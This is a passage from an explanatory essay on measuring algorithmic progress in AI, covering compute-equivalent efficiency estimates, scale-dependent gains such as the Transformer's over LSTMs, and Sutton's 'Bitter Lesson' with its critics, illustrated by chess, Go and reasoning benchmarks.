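| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
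| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Mostly pretraining | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, overall guess | Catching up | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own guess | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The range for the first estimate is wider than the original one because Ho's table uses updated data. The disagreement matters to people who forecast whether AI systems could speed up their own development. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether progress would keep accelerating if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of his runs, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all his other inputs combined.

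Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argues that three well-known figures of 3 to 4 times a year agree only by coincidence. The first comes from the 2024 study. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which may involve double counting, according to the post. If a laboratory buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses might fall from 60 to 40 per cent before its engineers restore it to 60. Someone might count that recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, although the growth in compute already includes it. The third figure measures the fall in the cost of running models, which the post attributes mostly to training small models on the output of large ones.

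The post estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and one correction to the balance of model size and data, have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018. To test this, it compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. One plausible way to divide the factor of 600 is 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from using the hardware better and 8 from better data. These are guesses by someone who reports no experience of training language models, but they show that a large fall in cost can include only a modest improvement in algorithms. The post puts reasoning in a separate category that efficiency figures don't really measure.

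### Gains that appear only at scale

A single compute-equivalent gain assumes that a method helps a small model as much as a large one. Whether it does depends on how the two methods' errors fall as compute grows. A language model's pretraining loss roughly follows

loss = L₀ + a / C^α

where L₀ is the part that no amount of training removes, and a and α depend on the method. Setting the old method's loss at compute C′ equal to the new method's at compute C gives

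C′ / C = K × C^(α_new / α_old − 1)

where K is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is K at any scale. If the new method's exponent is a quarter larger, the gain grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute Transformers saved compared with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted curves to the compute levels of 2017 gave a gain of about 77 times. Most other changes since 2017 gave small gains that did not grow with scale.

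They then reconstructed the progress from 2012 to 2023. At the compute levels of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the Transformer was worth a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected the balance between model size and data, was worth 3.7, and the other changes together 2.6. The product is about 3,360, less than the 22,000 implied by the 2024 study. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose gains depend on the amount of compute, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be only about 20.

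Ho and Berg suggested that the gain from reasoning was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on their tests. The 2024 study estimated the Transformer's gain at almost two years of progress, or nearly a factor of 8, which is less than the factor of 10 for reasoning. But reasoning's gain is smaller than the Transformer's if Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of 77 or 352 are used instead. The comparison is loose in any case, because the gain from reasoning concerns test scores and the Transformer's concerns the prediction of text.

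The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same later improvement, worth a constant factor of 2. Their efficiency appears to grow 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. Only the compute increases across the series, and the LessWrong post calls this "milking" a single change.

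In smaller experiments, too, many improvements depend little on scale but are modest. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three widely used improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5 on a small version of GPT-2, compared with 10 to 50 for the Transformer at large scale. Another technique, which saves memory, seemed of little use in 2019 because researchers had tested it mainly on small models that didn't need the saving.

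The figure of 352 is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, so the LSTM curve must be extrapolated over roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. An error of 0.1 in the exponent of the gain would change the result about threefold. Few people have tried to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues treated a later improvement, a design called mixture of experts, as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that it gave gains of 7 and 20 in other studies, and that the gain grew with compute. Scale may therefore matter more than Gundlach and colleagues found.

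An invented example shows what scale dependence does to credit. A new method has a gain of 10 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 100 at 10²² FLOP. Each cell gives the compute that the old method would need to do as well:

| | Training with 10¹⁸ FLOP | Training with 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10¹⁸ | 10²² |
| New method | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁴ |

The first and last cells are six tenfold steps apart. If the developer adopts the method first, the method gets credit for one step and compute for five. If the developer buys the compute first, compute gets credit for four steps and the method for two. One step exists only because both changed, so more precise measurement can't assign it to either. If the method's gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP had been a factor of 1, a test at that scale would have found no benefit, even though the old method would need 100 times the compute to match it at 10²² FLOP.

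The gain from reasoning training may also depend on the scale of the base model. RL on checkable answers needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and Shen and colleagues' chess models gained more from RL when they had already been trained on more games. Forethought thinks this kind of RL probably depends strongly on scale, but says no experiment has measured its gain as a function of compute. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Epoch AI's factor of 9 for o1 is therefore an estimate for a model of GPT-4o's size, and the factor could be close to 1 for a much smaller model and well above 9 for a larger one.

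## The argument from the chess record: Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and its critics

People also use the chess and Go results to predict which kind of AI research will succeed next. The best-known argument of this kind is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He meant search and learning, which he thought would keep improving however much computation became available.

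### Sutton's argument

Sutton finds the same pattern in computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision:

1. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning instead.

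Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computation. Researchers plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like one of the few ways to improve. Soon far more computation is available, and methods that can use it perform better. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods of discovery, not what people have already discovered.

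The argument depends on how fast each approach improves. Suppose a chess program with a lot of hand-written knowledge starts 100 Elo points ahead of a simpler one. Computer speed doubles every two years, and each doubling adds 36 points to the simpler program, as it did to Rebel. If the other program does not improve, the simpler one catches up in 5.6 years. If programmers add 10 points a year to the other program through new knowledge, catching up takes 12.5 years, and if they add 18, it never happens. This example assumes that the program with more knowledge gains nothing from faster computers, but Stockfish, which had a hand-written evaluation function for years, gained from both added knowledge and faster computers.

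### Simon and Munakata's forecast

In 1997 Simon and Munakata had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from Deep Blue's victory. They wrote that speed alone cannot solve complex problems. They expected that, given enough knowledge, the ability to recognise familiar situations "will gradually replace speed and brute-force search as the main tool" for building strong systems.

They argued that programs would have to learn patterns for themselves instead of having people supply this knowledge by hand, and that Deep Blue had shown the need for systems that learn from published games and their own analyses. They named neural networks as one way to do this. They also expected recognition to need a lot of computation, since recognising sights and sounds may take more computation than anything else the human brain does.

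AlphaZero, which learned from its own games, and Stockfish, whose network learned from the program's searches, did much of what Simon and Munakata had recommended. The programs' success fits Sutton's argument equally well, because the patterns came from large-scale learning. The two forecasts are less opposed than they look, because Simon and Munakata meant any knowledge a program contains, while Sutton was criticising knowledge that people put in.

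Simon and Munakata do disagree with Sutton about search. They expected recognition to replace it as the main tool, while Sutton expects it to keep producing gains. The record in board games supports Sutton, since AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 points without search and Stockfish still searches hundreds of millions of positions a second. Early language models fit Simon and Munakata's prediction better, because they answered from learned patterns with little further computation. Reasoning models have partly reversed that by using much more computation on each answer.

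### How well the four cases fit

Sutton writes that most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. But Marsland and Björnsson reported that same year that most of the effort in computer chess had gone into search, with less attention to knowledge. The abstract of the *IJCAI 1991 Panel*, a discussion of chess at an AI conference, attributed the field's low standing partly to its own success, since people could ask why anyone should work on anything but brute force. Sutton's account better fits the 1970s, or AI researchers who did not write chess programs. Deep Blue is also a poor example of computation beating knowledge, because its builders spent most of the year before the match on hand-written evaluation.

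Sutton writes that efforts in Go to avoid search by using human knowledge proved "irrelevant, or worse" once search ran at scale. Yet the first AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master both learned from human games, so human knowledge was useful in developing the program. Search alone was also not enough, since programs with Monte Carlo tree search reached professional level only after DeepMind added neural networks.

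Sutton gives no measurements for speech or vision. He describes a 1970s speech recognition competition, sponsored by the American defense research agency DARPA, in which statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced features that people had designed. Better training methods and more labelled examples may also have contributed to both successes, and he does not separate their effects from that of computation.

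The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, which found strong agreement with Sutton's principles. But conference papers mainly show what researchers thought was worth trying, so we cannot tell from a trend among them what caused better results. The article also describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which general techniques for stabilising training did better than techniques specific to that field. This supports Sutton's preference for general methods, but it does not show that computation produced the gain, since people had designed both kinds of technique.

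### Human design inside the general methods

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that general methods still need a great deal of human ingenuity, but in different places. His main example was the convolutional network, a common design for recognising images. Its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton had also mentioned this feature, but as one of the few things modern vision systems still build in.

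A convolutional network can detect a pattern three pixels wide and three high with 9 weights, which it applies across the whole image. A network with a separate detector at each of 10,000 places would need 90,000 weights and would have to learn the pattern again at every place. Brooks thought that making a network learn for itself that a pattern is the same wherever it appears would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

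Brooks made the same point about training data. One network had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error people avoid because they know stop signs are red. Developers could collect and label more images until the network learned this, but he thought doing so would build in human knowledge just as much as writing a rule about color.

The AlphaGo tests support parts of both arguments. Hand-written Go features added only about 115 points, so people's knowledge of the game mattered little, as Sutton would expect. Changes to the network's design, which depended on human skill, added about 1,200, as Brooks would expect.

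Sutton has since said, in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. This position answers much of Brooks's criticism but makes the lesson harder to test, because some methods that scale also contain human knowledge of the problem.

The null-move heuristic, which Marsland and Björnsson describe, is one of these. The program lets the side to move skip its turn, then searches less deeply than usual. If the score is still good enough to cut the line off, the program stops searching it, on the assumption that a real move would be good enough too. This saves a lot of work at any speed, so it counts as a general method that scales. But it relies on the fact that in chess, making a move is almost always better than passing. Most programs switch it off in the endgame, where that is more often false.

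### Selected cases and cheaper computation

Sutton chose four prominent fields in which general methods had won, but he does not say in how many fields people tried such methods and failed. Four wins would be strong evidence out of four attempts, but not out of twenty. His phrase "in the long run" also makes failures hard to count, because where hand-built knowledge still leads, computation may not have caught up yet. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the lesson has kept holding but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to apply.

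The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Game over for pure LLMs*, calls the thesis overstated and describes it as the claim that progress always comes from scaling and never from hand engineering. Sutton's claim is weaker. He grants that built-in knowledge always helps at first and that knowledge and computation need not conflict, though he thinks they usually do in practice. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he called the lesson an empirical observation about a particular period and said it need not hold for the next 70 years.

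The price of computation is also falling less dependably than it was. Brooks noted in 2019 that some computer architects thought the doubling time for a single chip's computation was lengthening from one year to twenty. Developers nevertheless used about 10 million times as much compute to train language models in 2023 as in 2012. Doubling every two years would have increased compute only about 45-fold. Most of the rest must have come from using more chips for longer and from chips better suited to neural networks. Budgets cannot keep growing at that rate, so past growth in compute is a weaker guide to the future than it would be if it had come from a steady fall in price.

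### What Sutton says about language models

Sutton only partly agrees with the many people who read his essay as a case for ever larger language models. He told Patel that such models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because learning from the internet let them scale enormously but the finite supply of text will eventually hold them back.

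This makes it hard to use the lesson to predict what will happen to language models. They will count as another victory for scaling if they keep improving with more compute, or as another method that relied too much on human knowledge if systems that learn from experience overtake them. Sutton has his own prediction, but the chess record doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, proposed a compromise in which learning from experience starts from a language model. Sutton replied that researchers could start with human knowledge, but that doing so had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because they became attached to it. His "always" is too strong for Go, where AlphaGo led to AlphaGo Zero within about two years. Patel later replied that imitation learning is continuous with learning from experience and complements it. Reasoning models support his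 view so far, since their reinforcement learning starts from a model pretrained on human text.

Sutton also called it a big mistake to rely on synthetic data, training examples generated by programs. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at a new company, Oak Lab, explained that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. Both have a commercial interest in a different approach. Andrew Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, doubts that human data are running out. He writes that leading models train on hundreds of terabytes, out of an estimated 180 zettabytes the world has digitized. Five hundred terabytes would be less than a hundred-millionth of the total, though much of the rest is presumably video, duplicate files or machine records that would teach a model little.

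### From games to benchmarks

Even if Sutton is right about games, the lesson may not carry over to tests of reasoning, which differ from games in several ways:

| | Chess and Go | Reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact, so a program can simulate every move | Exact for formal proofs and code, but seldom elsewhere |
| Result | Certain at the end of the game | Depends on an answer key or a set of tests, which may contain errors |
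| Training material | Unlimited self-play | Problems that people wrote or designed a program to generate |
| Highest score | None in Elo, though draws reduce the gains | 100 per cent |
| Novelty | New positions in almost every game | Questions may appear in the training data |
| Computation | Often published and easy to control | Often secret |

The strongest objection to the forecast is that language lacks the exact rules and unlimited self-play of games. Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, makes it in ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. In a game, a program can generate data for free, of uniform quality and from whichever positions it needs to study. People have to write texts, and the quality of a text depends on what its writer wanted to achieve. In her slides for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Rogers adds that generated examples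 can teach a model what a summary looks like but cannot supply the facts in it.

Mathematics and programming are closer to games. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is more like standard planning than learning about the physical world is. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he counts AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, and the programming assistant Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery. Both can check their results against a clear standard, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs correctly. Chess is therefore a reasonable guide to reasoning models where a program can check the answers, but a poor one in history, law or medical advice, where no fixed set of rules determines the result.

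The other differences affect the measurement of progress more than the forecast. A benchmark's ceiling can hide an improvement, as draws between strong programs can in chess. If 5 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 95 per cent, and so will a later model that is better on harder problems outside the test.

Leaked test questions can distort the score and the division of credit between training and longer thinking. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of a test. On the other questions, it scores 50 per cent with short answers and 60 per cent with long ones. Its total rises from 65 to 72 per cent, so longer thinking appears to add 7 points instead of the 10 it adds on new questions. Training gets credit for the memorised answers, although they are not evidence of reasoning. Sutton thinks language models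 are a poor way to do science partly because nobody outside the laboratories really knows what information the models have been given. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a model on questions written after its training ended, but they have to do this again for each new model.

Secrecy about compute is a practical obstacle with no equivalent in chess. Hippke could run old and new chess programs on his own machine, while Epoch AI had to make assumptions about o1's base model and training compute. Researchers can still run controlled experiments on open models, as Yue and colleagues did, but the results may not hold for much larger commercial models trained differently.

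### "Mere brute force"

Some people who say that a machine won by brute force mean that it is not intelligent, or that its victory should not count as an intellectual achievement, rather than making a claim about what caused the win. Seirawan, who credited Deep Blue's win to calculation, called computers "really quite dumb" in the same essay. Sutton reports that researchers who favored human knowledge dismissed the machine's search partly because people do not play chess that way.

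The argument began before Deep Blue won a match. Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess*, quotes an online post by the AI researcher Drew McDermott about a New York Times article on the first match. In the article, Simon, the philosopher John Searle and others discussed whether the machine was "really" intelligent. Two people could agree about Deep Blue's speed, its search extensions and each feature of its evaluation function, and still answer that question differently. The answer depends on how they define intelligence, which cannot be settled by playing versions of a program against each other.

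"Brute force" in the technical sense only partly describes Deep Blue, because the machine spent most of its effort on selected lines. Someone who used the term to explain why Deep Blue won would have to revise that explanation, but someone who used it to mean that calculation is not thought would not have to revise anything. AlphaZero was much more selective, but a critic could still deny that it was thinking by calling it mere pattern matching.

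Similar remarks about reasoning models can also mean two things. "It only scored well because it thought for hours" may mean that most of the score came from test-time compute, which researchers can check by running the model at several thinking budgets. It may also mean that a score obtained this way isn't a sign of intelligence, which those runs would not test.
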